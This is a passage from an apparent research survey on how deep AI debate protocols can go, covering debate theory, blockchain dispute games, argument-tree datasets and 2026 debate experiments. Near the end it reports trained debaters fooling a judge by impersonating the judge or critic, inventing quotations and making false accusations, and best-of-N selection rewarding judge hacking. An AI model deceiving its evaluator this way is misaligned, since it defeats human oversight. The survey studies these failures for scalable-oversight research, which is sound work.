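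For a calculation with *T* steps, the honest debater needs time on the order of *T* log *T*, while the number of human judgements doesn't grow with *T*. This holds even against a liar with unlimited computing power. Alice can't hide an error in a step she hasn't written down yet, and Bob can check every step by predicting how a person would judge it.

Doubly-efficient debate suits arguments in which every detail matters. For example, a misplaced comma in a contract can cost a company millions, so the company needs to know that every passage is right. The argument that every passage is right is extremely unstable, so prover-estimator debate would reject it even if it were correct. In doubly-efficient debate, Bob can point to the comma, and the judge needs to read only the sentence around it.

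However, Alice can use this method only if the whole argument is short enough to write out. She can list 4,096 claims, but she can't list every possible factor of a number used in encryption, or every number in a range with 1,000 binary digits.

Stability also matters if people's judgements vary. In one of the paper's examples, Alice reviews studies on whether caffeine helps students learn, and excludes one because she thinks 75% of people would find a clear flaw in its methods. If Bob disputes this, the judge's side asks a sample of people, and Alice wins if the result is close enough to 75%. Small errors in such estimates hardly affect an average over many answers, but a single error can reverse the result if the question is whether the number of "yes" answers is odd or even.

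Brown-Cohen and colleagues therefore limit how much the final answer can change when the probabilities of individual judgements change slightly. They call this limit *K*, and the number of human judgements grows with *K*² instead of with the length of the argument. Even with *K* at 1, the paper's formula, using natural logarithms, requires almost 20 million samples to settle one disputed step. The researchers also published a computer-checked proof with different constants, and advise readers to trust those constants if in doubt. Even with the full number of samples, the proof guarantees only that the honest debater wins at least 60% of the time, so the company would have to repeat the debate and take the majority result.

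In *How to Avoid Debate*, Chen, Kalai and Xi (2026) also remove the opponent, so a single AI system has to prove its work to the judge. Li and colleagues explain that this can work if the final answer survives errors in a small share of the human judgements, or if those judgements follow a suitable algebraic pattern. The system must also fix the whole calculation at the start, whereas a recursive debate can work out each part of the argument when the dispute reaches it.

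A single argument may need more than one of these methods. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest that debaters could prove mathematical subclaims in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step, and use prover-estimator debate for claims that rest on uncertain evidence. For example, a medical argument might combine a long statistical derivation with the results of 30 drug trials. The computer would check the derivation, where one mistake could invalidate the conclusion, and the debate would cover only the trials, where a few mistakes might not change the conclusion.

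## How do blockchain dispute games set depth limits and clocks?

Some blockchains already run recursive disputes with fixed depth limits. Two parties who disagree about the result of a computation repeatedly halve the disputed part until they disagree about a single instruction. A contract, a program stored on the blockchain, then judges the dispute by executing that instruction. The designers can calculate the maximum number of levels before any dispute starts.

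### Refereed delegation

The method comes from research on cloud computing. *Practical delegation of computation using multiple servers* (Canetti, Riva and Rothblum, 2011) considers a client with a weak computer who asks several servers to run a program and can't trust any of them. The client can find the right answer as long as at least one server is honest. Brown-Cohen and colleagues cite this research as a model similar to AI debate.

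Suppose the program adds up the 1,024 digits from the earlier example, one digit per step. One server reports 4,600 and the other 4,664. Both agree that the total starts at zero. The client asks each for the running total after 512 steps. If the answers match, the client keeps the second half of the steps, and otherwise it keeps the first half. Either way, the servers agree at the start of the remaining 512 steps and disagree at the end, so the client can ask about the middle of those. After ten questions, only one step remains. The client adds that digit itself and learns which server is wrong. Each question halves the number of steps in dispute, so a computation of *T* steps needs log₂(*T*) levels, rounded up.

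In most programs, the servers would have to report the computer's whole memory rather than a running total, so they send a hash, a short code calculated from the memory. Finding two different memories with the same hash is practically impossible, so a server that sends a hash has committed itself to every bit of that memory. This removes the vagueness of the memory descriptions in Barnes and colleagues' long computation.

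At the last step, one server supplies the few pieces of memory that the disputed instruction uses and shows that they match the agreed hash. In *Permissionless Refereed Tournaments* (2022), the referee's work grows only with the logarithms of the number of steps and the size of the memory. The players do more work because they must rehash the whole memory for each halving. Even so, *Refereed delegation of computation* (2013) reports that the method was practical enough for a prototype that handled Windows programs on live cloud servers.

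More branches reduce the number of levels here too. *BitVMX* (2024), which describes a dispute system for Bitcoin, gives the example of a program with 2^32 steps, or about four billion. A dispute over this program takes 32 rounds with two branches, 16 with four, and eight with 16. But using 16 branches takes 15 hashes in each round, or 120 in total, compared with 32 in total for two branches. The parties agree on a maximum number of rounds at the start, which limits the length of the program they can dispute.

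A client with many questions may need only one check for all of them. In *Refereed Learning* (2025), two provers answer each question, and the client consults a trusted source the first time they disagree. From then on, the client uses only the answers of the prover who was right. This works only if one prover never makes a mistake. In a debate, a single mistake by the honest debater could lead the judge to trust the liar on every later question.

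### The limits on Optimism and Arbitrum

Optimism and Arbitrum process transactions outside the Ethereum blockchain and post claims about the results to it. Withdrawals rely on these claims, so a false one could allow theft. Anyone can normally dispute a claim, with a contract on Ethereum as the judge.

The table gives Optimism's standard values, from its *Fault proofs reference*, and the values for Arbitrum One, Arbitrum's main network. The Arbitrum values come from *BoLD*, Arbitrum's guide to its dispute protocol. Both pages are undated, so these are the values as of December 2026. Individual networks can choose different values. Bonds are deposits in ether (ETH), Ethereum's currency.

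| | Optimism | Arbitrum One |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum depth | 73 levels | 68 halvings |
| Stages | 30 levels to find a block of transactions, 43 to find an instruction in it | 26 halvings for blocks, 19 for groups of instructions, 23 for single instructions |
| Time | 3.5 days for each side | A claim needs 6.4 days without a rival |
| Bond | For every move, rising from 0.08 to 60 ETH | For every stage, falling from 3,600 to 555 to 79 ETH |

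Both depth limits follow from the size of the largest possible dispute. Optimism's first 30 levels are enough to search about a billion blocks. The next level is a claim about the whole computation inside the disputed block. The remaining 42 levels repeatedly halve that computation, which is enough to search about 4.4 trillion instructions. *OP Stack Configurability* explains that the designers chose a depth of 73 so that the longest computation would fit. Arbitrum allows the same number of instructions per block but divides the 42 halvings into two stages.

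The stages reduce the number of hashes players have to compute, since they must commit to one at every point they might need to defend. Hashes for every instruction in one block would take up terabytes. On Arbitrum, players first list hashes for up to 67 million blocks. They then list hashes for about 524,000 groups of instructions in the disputed block, and finally for only the 8.4 million instructions in the disputed group.

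### What happens when the clock runs out?

Optimism's clocks work like chess clocks. When one side moves, its clock stops and the other side's starts. The side attacking the original claim makes up to 37 moves, so it has a little over two hours for each on average. Ethereum adds a new block every 12 seconds, so posting a move should normally take much less than two hours.

The extra time matters because an attacker could pay the people who assemble Ethereum's blocks to leave out an opponent's moves. *Economic Censorship Games in Fraud Proofs* (2025) examines this threat to BoLD, which Arbitrum launched on February 12, 2025. An honest party needs to post at most about 60 moves during a week of roughly 50,000 blocks. But a successful attacker could steal around $10 billion, so even an expensive attempt to censor those moves might be worthwhile.

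Players on the same side of an Optimism dispute can also inherit each other's clocks, so an honest player might take over after a malicious one has used nearly all the time. The contract therefore extends the other side's clock to three hours if a move would leave it with less. The minimum is six hours when the dispute enters a single block, because players have to run a program to produce the new hashes. It is 27 hours before the final instruction, in case the contract needs a large piece of data that other players must have time to check. Even if every move triggered an extension, the extensions would add only about ten days.

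In Optimism's *Fault Dispute Game*, a claim stands if nobody has successfully countered it when time runs out. Suppose Alice posts a result and Bob attacks it. If Alice doesn't reply in time, Bob's attack stands and her result falls. If she replies and Bob runs out of time, her result stands.

This resembles the school-debating rule that Demski criticized for rewarding whoever speaks last. On Optimism, however, backward induction favors honesty. A false claim at level 73 loses when the contract runs the instruction. A false claim at level 72 therefore loses to an honest reply at level 73, and the same reasoning applies at each level up to the original claim. This requires a guaranteed time to reply, because otherwise a liar could make a false claim just before the other side's clock expired.

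Arbitrum times the claims instead of the players. A claim's timer runs only while no rival claim contradicts it. If a player splits a claim in two, Arbitrum adds the smaller of the two halves' times to the claim's own, because the claim is true only if both halves are. If a player stalls, the opponent's claims have no rival, so their timers keep running toward the 6.4 days needed to win. Even after the contract has run the disputed instruction, the winner has to wait for the timer to reach that total.

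Arbitrum's *BoLD configuration parameters* includes a grace period in which people can intervene, with a recommended length of 48 hours, but no extension for late moves. According to Arbitrum's *A gentle introduction*, a disputed claim takes at most two periods of 6.4 days, a two-day grace period and a little time for computation, or about 15 days.

Dividing a dispute into stages lets an attacker gain time. Arbitrum Foundation's *BoLD reimbursing challenge bonds* describes an attacker who posts a false claim and moves straight to the next stage before anyone can respond. An honest player can't contest the new claim until they have worked through the halvings above it, and the new claim's timer keeps running in the meantime.

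### Why do the bonds change with depth?

On Optimism, players get their bond back if their claim stands. Otherwise, the bond goes to whoever countered the claim. An honest player therefore loses nothing by going deeper, whereas a debater who makes recursion payments loses them even after winning.

Each bond is about 9.5% larger than the one above it. Optimism's *OP Stack Specification* recommends that a bond at least cover the cost of a reply. That cost can be much higher at the bottom because the contract may need that large piece of data. Optimism's *Incentivizing Honesty and Participation in the OP Stack's Fault Proof System* warns that if the bond rose sharply only at the last level, an attacker could outspend honest players by making false claims just above it. The gradual increase makes this attack less profitable.

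That design's example used a maximum of 200 million gas, the unit Ethereum uses to price computation. The current specification uses 300 million, which raises the last bond from 40 to 60 ETH at the assumed gas price. A dispute that reaches the maximum depth now ties up about 691 ETH, with 361 from the side attacking the original claim and 330 from the side defending it.

Arbitrum instead requires its largest bond before the dispute begins, to discourage people from posting false claims at all. Its earlier protocol required a stake of only 1 ETH, according to Arbitrum's *Chain params*, compared with 3,600 ETH now. People who can't afford that much can pool their money.

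Most of the losing side's bonds on Arbitrum One go to the network's treasury. Arbitrum's *BoLD FAQ* gives the reward for people who post bonds to defend the network as 1%. If the winners received most of the money, an attacker could challenge their own false claim and recover much of their loss.

### Problems and later changes

The depth limits have caused less trouble than the money needed to reach them. An audit of Optimism's dispute game by the security firm Spearbit (2024) found that an attacker with more funds than an honest player could counter that player's defense of a true claim. It also found that the game miscalculated a clock extension if the first stage had at most one level, though that stage has 30 in the standard game.

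Base, a network built on Optimism's software, replaced this kind of dispute on May 28, 2026. Base said it made the change because withdrawals took at least seven days and false claims could stand if challengers couldn't afford to dispute them all. Its new system has no levels. Secure hardware normally checks the computation, and anyone can override a false result with a zero-knowledge proof, a cryptographic proof that a contract can check without repeating the computation. Results backed by both methods become final after one day. Results backed by only one took seven days at first, which Base reduced to five in June.

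Optimism's specification now also includes a dispute game with a single round of zero-knowledge proof. If nobody challenges a claim before the deadline, it stands without proof. If somebody does challenge it, the claim fails unless someone supplies a valid proof in time, so a liar can't win a dispute by staying silent.

People can still overrule the result of an Optimism dispute. The standard rules give an official called the Guardian 3.5 days after a game ends to cancel it if the system has failed. The Guardian can also switch to a version of the game that only approved participants can play, which is the version new standard networks start with.

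### What could a debate use?

Separate clocks would be useful in a debate because, unlike a shared depth limit, they show which debater caused a delay. Each AI debater could have its own budget of computing time, with a guaranteed minimum for every reply. But the debater who runs out first isn't always the one stalling. On a blockchain, an honest player can find the first error by running the program and comparing hashes, but an honest debater facing an obfuscated argument could use its whole budget looking for an error and lose on time.

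Debaters could also work in stages, starting with an outline and giving details only for the part in dispute. Players who run the same program correctly get identical hashes at every step, but debaters would have nothing that precise. Even if both were honest, they could break down the same argument differently and use the same words to mean different things.

Bonds would work in AI debate only if the judge's final ruling were reliable. Optimism can safely take 60 ETH from a player who makes a false claim at the last level because the contract can execute any instruction the game reaches. If two debaters disagree about whether a study's methods were sound, they may never reach a claim that the judge can settle with the same confidence. An honest debater could then lose a large bond because of the judge's mistake.

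A blockchain dispute's depth limit covers the longest computation the rules allow, so if the contracts work as intended, only the clock can end the dispute too early. By contrast, nobody can calculate in advance how deep a debate about whether a medicine is safe will go, because the number of steps depends on how the debaters break down the argument and what the judge already understands.

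## How deep do real arguments go when they are broken down?

Most arguments written out as trees are between one and five levels deep, but the collectors often fixed the depth in advance, and many writers stopped once the argument seemed good enough. The trees from the OpenAI physics debates are the closest to what a recursive debate would need, but the debaters wrote out less than half of some trees.

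### Physics questions

The OpenAI team took its questions from *Thinking Physics*, a book of short, tricky problems that need little calculation. One asks what happens to the water level when a floating ice cube with a large air bubble in it melts. Barnes and colleagues looked for questions that smart judges often get wrong and that have no single decisive argument, so that debaters have to combine several lines of reasoning. These criteria favor questions whose arguments break down into large trees.

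Each node in the later trees is a subquestion with an honest and a dishonest answer. Barnes and Christiano count around 30 nodes in each of their partial trees for the honest side, with less than half of the tree expanded, so a complete tree would have more than about 60. With two subquestions under each node, a tree that size needs at least five levels below the top question (1 + 2 + 4 + 8 + 16 + 32 = 63). With three it needs at least four levels, and with four at least three. A tree with some short branches could be much deeper.

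Another honest tree, for a question called "Three bergs", had more than 20 nodes, with only one branch finished. Its author expected to lose if the judge ruled on one particular node, because there might be no suitable Wikipedia quotation to support it. The honest debater would have had to rebuild that part of the argument around all the forces on the iceberg (gravity, buoyancy in water and buoyancy in air). The depth of an argument therefore depends partly on the available evidence, because a good quotation can end a branch that would otherwise need several more levels.

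Even the finished branches didn't always end in checkable claims. The largest disagreement at the bottom was between about 100% and 96%, and the judge often had to be at least 99% confident to favor the honest debater. Barnes and Christiano thought this was probably too much to ask. Suppose an argument depends on 32 independent claims all being true. The argument has a 72% chance of being true if each claim has a 99% chance, but only a 27% chance if each has a 96% chance, so a judge who can't distinguish 96% from 99% can't tell whether the argument is probably true.

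The trees for the dishonest arguments about an iceberg, a circular train track and a ball on a string have no natural depth, because a liar can keep splitting a false claim into plausible halves for as long as the rules allow.

### Claims about movie reviews

In *Evaluating Arguments One Step at a Time*, the research organization Ought (2020) tested whether a second level helps judges. An expert read one of Roger Ebert's movie reviews and wrote a claim about it that was true or false, and was at least 90% confident which. The expert then supported the claim with subclaims, and the subclaims with quotations from the review. A second expert chose quotations that undermined the argument.

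Each judge saw one step of the argument, such as a subclaim with its quotations, but never the review itself, and estimated how likely the subclaim was to be true. At least four people judged each step, and Ought accepted the main claim only if all the steps passed.

Ought compared three versions of each argument. At depth zero, judges saw only the main claim. At depth one, they also saw quotations directly below it, and at depth two, the expert's subclaims came between the main claim and the quotations. Ought capped the depth at two and asked the experts for claims that suited trees of that size. The depth-two trees had 4.2 steps on average. One step led from the subclaims to the main claim and the others each supported a subclaim, so there were about 3.2 subclaims per tree.

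| | Depth 0 | Depth 1 | Depth 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| True claims accepted | 2 of 25 | 9 of 25 | 10 of 24 |
| False claims accepted | 0 of 26 | 2 of 26 | 1 of 25 |
| Correct verdicts | 55% | 65% | 69% |

The first level helped judges accept more true claims. With the second, they accepted one more true claim and one fewer false one, but this took 4.5 times as many individual judgements. Ought doesn't treat this as evidence that depth two is better than depth one. Some judges at depth two also had up to 600 characters of text to work with instead of 400.

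The accuracy figures are fragile too. After seeing the data, Ought chose a separate pass mark for each depth to accept as many true claims as possible while keeping at least 80% of accepted claims true. Accuracy at depth two fell to 55% with another pass mark, which used the median judgement for each step. Judges disagreed widely about the same step and tended to believe claims whether or not they were true.

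Ought's review of the mistakes gives a better reason to want deeper trees. Under a third pass mark, judges wrongly accepted nine false claims, and in eight of them individual steps were too complicated. One false claim was that a reviewer was glad to see a movie's political statement spread around the world despite a ban in China. The subclaims were that the reviewer emphasized the movie's politics and was excited that it was spreading. The judges missed that the reviewer was excited about the movie's artistic view of history rather than its political statement. The second expert couldn't point this out because the rules allowed only quotations as rebuttals.

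Judges also rejected 12 true claims, and in six of these cases the evidence was too indirect for a small tree. For example, a critic can make it clear over a whole paragraph that a movie is good, even if no single sentence proves it.

More levels would allow smaller steps, but under Ought's rule they would also create more chances to reject a sound argument. If judges correctly pass each sound step 90% of the time, independently, they will accept a sound argument with four steps 66% of the time and one with 20 steps only 12%. A recursive debate avoids this problem because the judge rules on only one step, but the debaters then have to find the right one.

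### School science questions

The most detailed counts come from EntailmentBank, a collection of 1,840 argument trees for grade-school science questions. *Explaining Answers with Entailment Trees* (Dalvi, Jansen and colleagues, 2021) describes how three trained students wrote the trees. Each step had to make a single inference from the facts below it, and the tree had to include everything a young child would need to know. Another author reviewed the steps. The work took about 20 minutes per question.

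The average tree has 7.6 statements and 3.2 steps. Half of the trees have one or two steps, and the rest have three to 17. Most steps combine two facts.

A model that Dalvi and colleagues trained on these trees produced an argument of about average size, in answer to a question about whether cheese will melt in a fridge. In slightly shortened form, it looks like this:

```
The cheese will not melt in the fridge
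├── Cold things do not melt in cold places
└── The cheese will stay cold in the fridge
    ├── The cheese is in the fridge
    └── Things put in a fridge stay cold
        ├── Things put in a cold place stay cold
        └── A fridge is for cooling things
```

This tree has three steps and three levels, because each step supports the one above it. If two of the steps had both supported the third directly, the tree would have had only two levels. The number of steps is therefore an upper limit on the depth. With two facts per step, the largest trees, which have 17 steps, could have from five to 17 levels.

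Of the 340 questions that Dalvi and colleagues set aside for testing, 223 have trees with at most three steps. A depth limit of three levels is therefore enough for at least 66% of them, and a limit of five is enough for at least 85%. The true shares are probably higher, since many of the larger trees will have steps side by side, which don't add depth.

Other collections of questions that require several facts have smaller arguments. In Dalvi and colleagues' comparison, arguments average 2.4 facts in HotpotQA and 2.9 in StrategyQA, where online workers wrote in less detail. A third collection, eQASC, has exactly two facts and one step per argument by design. WorldTree, whose expert authors worked at a finer level of detail, averages 5.6 facts but doesn't put them in order, so its arguments have no definite depth.

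### Public controversies

On the debating website Kialo, users decide how deep an argument goes. Each discussion starts with a thesis, and users add claims for or against it, then claims for or against those. *Determining Relative Argument Specificity and Stance for Complex Argumentative Structures* (Durmus, Ladhak and Cardie, 2019) analyzed 741 discussions with 95,312 claims. The average discussion was five levels deep and had 127 claims, and most lines of argument ended after two to six levels.

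In one discussion, users debate whether we would like to live in the world of Harry Potter, and within three levels they are arguing about the punishment for one kind of spell. One first-level claim against living there is that magic increases people's capacity for harm. A second-level claim supports this with the example of the Unforgivable Curses, and a third-level claim opposes it on the grounds that using them leads to life imprisonment.

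A thesis gets far more replies than the average claim below it. Users attached 7,618 claims directly to a thesis, or about ten per discussion. A tree with five levels reaches a total of 127 claims if each claim below the thesis gets about one and a half replies on average. Even so, most of the claims are at the third level or deeper.

Other counts vary with the choice of discussions. In *Who has the last word?*, Boschi, Young and colleagues (2019) excluded trees with fewer than 20 arguments. The remaining trees had an average of 204 arguments but a median of 68, so a few very large discussions raised the average. A larger collection, described in *From Construction to Application* (Sahitaj, Ruiz-Dolz and colleagues, 2024), contains 636,213 claims from 5,687 English discussions, or about 112 per discussion.

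A claim on Kialo can either support or oppose the claim above it, and slightly more than half of the claims in Durmus and colleagues' data oppose it. Five levels on Kialo may therefore be an exchange of objections, whereas five levels in a physics tree break down one side's case.

Durmus and colleagues also tested whether language models could follow these arguments. The best model picked the more specific of two claims 75% of the time when they were next to each other on a path and 92% of the time when they were five levels apart, which suggests that the disputes do narrow. But the models found it harder to tell which side a claim supported when the two claims were farther apart. The best one was right 77% of the time for neighboring claims and 69% of the time for all pairs on the same path. Today's models are far stronger, but a human judge who reads only the bottom of a debate could have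 the same difficulty.

### What happens when models do the splitting?

Early models did poorly on trees with even two steps. Dalvi and colleagues gave a model about 30 sentences, some of them irrelevant, and asked it to build the correct tree. It got 79% of the one-step trees exactly right, 18% of the two-step trees, and none of those with six or more steps.

If a 21% chance of error at each step had been the only problem, the model would have matched about 63% of the two-step trees. The actual rate was lower, and the scoring may explain part of the difference. The same three facts can support a conclusion in one step or in two, but the automatic score counted only the dataset's version as correct. When people checked 50 trees from an easier form of the task, they accepted 58%, compared with about 36% for the automatic score. Larger trees have more valid arrangements, so this scoring is likely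 to penalize them more.

More recent evidence comes from recursive language models, which can call copies of themselves to work on parts of a long text. *Think, But Don't Overthink* (2026) compared recursion depths of one and two. One level of recursion raised DeepSeek v3.2's score on OOLONG, a test of reasoning over long texts, from 0% to 42.1%. But on a simple search for one fact in a long text, recursion reduced the model's accuracy from 100% to 70% and increased the time per question from 3.6 to 344.5 seconds.

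With a limit of two levels, the models made endless calls to further copies, invented facts and stopped following the required answer format. The depth limit alone couldn't prevent the endless calls, since a model can make any number of calls within two levels. The researchers recommend better stopping rules.

These results come from a single run with 20 samples per condition, so the fall to 70% means six extra mistakes. Newer models may handle a second level better. The task also differs from debate, because the copies divide up the reading of a text and no opponent checks their answers.

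In most systems that build arguments, the designers choose the maximum depth. *METGEN* (2022), an earlier system for science questions, adds steps until it proves the conclusion or reaches a preset limit. Betz's *syncIALO* uses language models to generate imitation Kialo discussions. It picks the most relevant arguments for and against each claim, then repeats this for every new argument until it reaches the maximum depth. The number of levels in these discussions therefore mostly reflects the program's setting, as does the depth of Guan and Hou's debates.

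Models of the reviewer's workload also assume a shape for the argument. *A Scalability Analysis of Quantitative Confidence Assessment Methods for Assurance Cases* (2026) represents a safety argument as a regular tree, which the paper acknowledges is artificial. With two subclaims per claim and two pieces of evidence under each of the lowest claims, a tree with three layers of claims gives the reviewer seven claims and eight pieces of evidence to assess. A fourth layer raises the totals to 15 claims and 16 pieces of evidence. The calculation shows how quickly a full review grows, but real safety arguments have much more varied structures.

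### Why are these depths hard to compare?

#### People stop for different reasons

EntailmentBank annotators stop breaking an argument down once it gives a young child all the necessary facts, while Kialo users stop when they have nothing to add or no longer care. Boschi and colleagues found that arguments in the middle of a Kialo tree draw the most replies and that replies become rarer further down. They suggest users may be getting tired, though they can't separate this from other causes with their data.

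The stopping point can change the verdict. Boschi and colleagues let an argument with no replies stand automatically, which is much the same rule as in the school debates that Demski criticized. In a chain where every reply attacks the one before, adding one more reply at the bottom reverses the result for every argument above it.

Arguments near the bottom of a debate can also look stronger only because fewer users read that far and reply. *Who has the last word?* models a balanced discussion, where replies are equally likely to support or attack. In that model, an argument with one reply has a 50% chance of standing, which falls to 12.5% with three replies.

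#### Experts can skip levels

Barnes and Christiano think experts can often be 90% confident in an answer without being able to write out, in a reasonable time, an argument that a layperson could check. An expert's reasoning may be short because it uses advanced concepts, which the expert may trust because of experience with similar problems. To convince a layperson, the expert has to replace each shortcut with an explanation or defend its use.

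Some arguments stay shallow because the debaters have no explanation to break down. The OpenAI team tried a question about the surprising behavior of slinkies. Videos clearly showed what happened, but neither the debaters nor the experimenters could easily find a convincing explanation of why, so the argument could end after one level with "watch the video". The team decided to avoid questions of this kind, so its physics trees don't show how common they are.

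#### A skeptical judge needs more than a willing listener

A listener who already believes that fridges keep food cold would not need any of the tree to accept that the cheese won't melt. A child might need all three levels. An opponent could ask how cold the fridge is, or at what temperature this cheese melts. Answering would take measurements that EntailmentBank's trees did not have to include.

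Dalvi and colleagues experimented with a model that explains one level at a time and lets the user choose which fact to explore next. This resembles a recursive debate, except that the user is curious rather than trying to win. A dishonest opponent in a debate can choose the longest branch every time. The depth limit therefore has to allow for the deepest branch an opponent might dispute, which is hard to estimate from the average depth.

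### Which depths does the evidence support?

The table shows who set the depth in each case. The depth ranges for the physics and science trees follow from the number of nodes or steps.

| Arguments | Who set the depth | Levels | Branching |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI physics questions | Debaters, who had not finished the trees | At least 5, 4 or 3 | 2, 3 or 4 respectively |
| Ought's movie reviews | Designers | At most 2 | About 3 subclaims |
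| EntailmentBank science questions | Trained authors, using the designers' standard | 1–3 for at least 66% of test questions | Usually 2 |
| Kialo controversies | Users | 5 on average | About 10 under the thesis, far fewer under each claim |
| Recursive language models | Experimenters | 1 or 2 | Chosen by the model |

For simple factual questions, one to three levels are usually enough to satisfy a cooperative reader, and five are enough for most of the others. Claims about a single page of text may need a similar number, but Ought's experiment can't confirm this because Ought limited it to two levels and chose claims to fit that limit.

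Public controversies often run to about five levels before people stop replying. This depth measures how long users keep arguing, and many of the disputes may still be unresolved when they stop.

The physics trees suggest a minimum of three to five levels, depending on the branching, for technical questions with a skeptical judge who isn't an expert, but they give no maximum. None of these collections measures the depth of arguments about whether a new medicine is safe or a large program is free of serious errors. In those arguments, the expert's shortcuts and the opponent's incentive to keep objecting could add many more levels.

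## What do experiments show about longer debates?

Most of the debate experiments published in 2026 make debates longer by adding turns rather than levels. Only one trained AI debaters to narrow a dispute level by level, and it didn't compare different depths. None of the experiments measured how verdicts change as the depth limit rises.

Experiments with extra turns have had mixed results. Adding rebuttals made no difference in one experiment and helped a handicapped judge in another. In a third, it helped with programming problems and puzzles but hurt with formal proofs.

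### Extra speeches without training

*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* tests whether rebuttals improve verdicts when nobody is training the debaters. A strong model solves a problem, a critic agrees or disagrees with the solution, and a weaker model judges whether the solution is correct. In the short version of the debate, the judge sees only the solution and the critic's opening. The full version adds rebuttals. The researchers used 976 programming problems and 120 visual puzzles from ARC-AGI-2, with five pairings of debater and judge.

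In three pairings, the full debate raised the judge's score by 7 to 16 percentage points over a baseline in which only the model that wrote the solution argued. (The score, macro-F1, gives equal weight to correct and incorrect solutions.) The short version did just as well, and the judge reached the same verdict with both versions 94–99% of the time. In the other two pairings, neither version helped.

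Debate helped when the critic was better than the judge at recognizing wrong solutions and the judge checked what the critic said. The table shows how often judges did their own checking when they reached the right verdict.

| Debater and judge | Did debate help? | Solution only | Solution and critic's opening | Full debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B and Qwen3.5-35B | Yes | 94% | 97% | 98% |
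| Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash | Yes | 78% | 100% | 91% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.5 | Yes | 98% | 100% | 100% |
| gpt-oss-120B and gpt-oss-20B | No | 67% | 16% | 31% |
| Qwen3.5-35B and Qwen3-4B | No | 61% | 25% | 53% |

In the last two pairings, the judges checked less once they could read a critic's opinion, and often just summarized what the critic had said. They checked about twice as often after a full debate as after the opening alone, but their scores didn't improve. Each of these percentages comes from only about 40 transcripts, so the apparent effect of the rebuttals could be partly due to chance.

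Longer debates can also make a judge worse. In *MADRAG* (2026), a system for grading essays, one model argues in an essay's favor, another raises objections, and a judge gives the score. Adding a second round sharply reduced the scores' agreement with the reference grades. The researchers suspect that the longer exchanges were wordier, drifted off topic and contained more contradictions.

A debate's effect also depends on the judge. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 each had three turns of up to 100 words to argue about little-known scientific and technological developments. The debates raised human judges' accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%. When AI models judged, GPT-5.2's accuracy rose from 84.8% to 90.4%, while Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, though that could be due to chance. Every debate had the same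 number of turns, so the experiment can't show whether one or two turns would have been enough.

### Choosing the answers a judge likes best

Debaters in training gradually learn what persuades the judge, which a one-off evaluation can't capture. *Debate with Self-Play Best-of-N Optimization* (2026), by the research group Arcadia Alignment, approximates this process without training a model. It uses best-of-N sampling, which generates several answers and keeps the one the judge rates highest. Choosing from more answers makes the winner more convincing, but not necessarily more correct. If the judge's approval rises while accuracy falls, the process is selecting for judge hacking.

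The 28 questions covered programming, visual puzzles from ARC-AGI-1 and mathematical proofs in Lean. For each question, Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote 50 solutions, 50 critiques of each solution and 20 rebuttals to each critique. A weaker model, Qwen3.6-35B, gave a one-word verdict, and the group used the probability the model assigned to "yes" as the score. The group measured whether the selected solution was correct, which matters more for training than whether the judge was right about each debate.

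Without a critic, selecting the programming solutions the judge rated highest lowered accuracy. Adding a critique removed this effect, and a rebuttal raised accuracy further. On the puzzles, selection improved accuracy even without a debate, and a rebuttal also raised it. On the Lean proofs, a critique reduced judge hacking, but a rebuttal made the judge more likely to accept a solution and lowered accuracy.

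The group also tested whether the debates helped only because they contained more text, by letting the model think without a debate for as long as the longest critique and rebuttal combined. Debate still did better than this extra thinking on programming and puzzles, but worse on Lean.

Arcadia Alignment concludes that "deeper debates are more robust to judge hacking", but "deeper" here means two or three turns instead of one. The judge always rules on the whole solution. The evidence is also weak, since the main programming result comes from ten questions and its small accuracy gains weren't statistically significant.

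Choosing the most damaging of ten critiques instead of a random one barely changed overall accuracy. A follow-up comment on the post reports that averaging the judge's score over many critiques helped much more. The extra critiques therefore seem to have helped mostly by making the score less noisy.

#### A right verdict for a wrong reason

One published critique shows how adding turns differs from adding levels. It concerns a programming problem that asks how many random steps it takes, on average, to visit every point in a network. In one small case, the network is three points in a row and the walk starts in the middle. The program's formula gives 6.

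A weak critique also gives 6, so it offers no counterexample, and the judge gives the program a 59% chance of being correct. A stronger critique gives 4 as the correct answer, and the judge's estimate falls to zero. The post presents this as a successful counterexample, but the correct answer is 5. The walker takes one step to reach an end and another to return to the middle. From there, each attempt has an even chance of reaching the other end, and each failure adds two steps, so the walker needs three more steps on average.

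The judge correctly ruled that the program is wrong, even though the critic's central claim was false. In a recursive debate, the dispute could have narrowed to the claim that the answer is 4. Under the 2019 OpenAI rules, the critic would have lost the whole debate if the judge had rejected that claim. Extra levels therefore require the honest side to be accurate at every step, while extra turns may let a judge overlook a mistake in an argument for the right conclusion.

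Longer debates are expensive to study in this way. Three turns required about 52,500 calls to the debater model and cost around $500 per question. A fourth turn, with 20 responses to each rebuttal, would add a million calls, or about $10,000 more per question at the same price per call.

### Training debaters with a third turn

Kenton and colleagues trained a model instead of selecting from its answers. They used a Gemini 2.5 Flash-class model for both Alice and Bob, with the weaker Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite as the judge. They compared formats A (Alice's solution only), AB (plus Bob's critique) and ABA (plus Alice's rebuttal). After training, they would keep only Alice's first response, so they mainly measured how often that solution was correct.

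With the standard judge, accuracy peaked at 74.7% in AB and 72.6% in A. Training on the known correct answers reached 77.3%, so debate closed about 45% of the gap between A and that result. AB also kept accuracy near its peak as training continued, whereas accuracy in A fell as Alice learned to fool the judge, for example by inserting comments that impersonated the judge or Bob. In preliminary runs, adding a rebuttal brought no further benefit because the judge was already robust.

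The researchers then weakened the judge by turning off its reasoning and limiting its response to fewer than 50 words. With this weaker judge, the third turn helped. The judge's verdicts stayed most reliable in ABA, followed by AB and then A, and Alice's accuracy followed the same order. With ABA, the weaker judge trained Alice to nearly the same accuracy as the standard judge did with AB. Its verdicts in ABA still became less reliable during training, but at a similar rate to the standard judge's in AB.

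The transcripts are less encouraging than the accuracy figures. Bob learned to invent quotations and falsely accuse Alice of misreading the question. When Alice could reply, she used capital letters and accusations of her own. Still, the judge seemed to pay more attention to the mathematics in ABA debates than in AB debates. Kenton and colleagues call this a tentative sign that the extra turn helps, but acknowledge that neither debater learned to argue as the researchers had hoped.

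#### When the critic gets the last word

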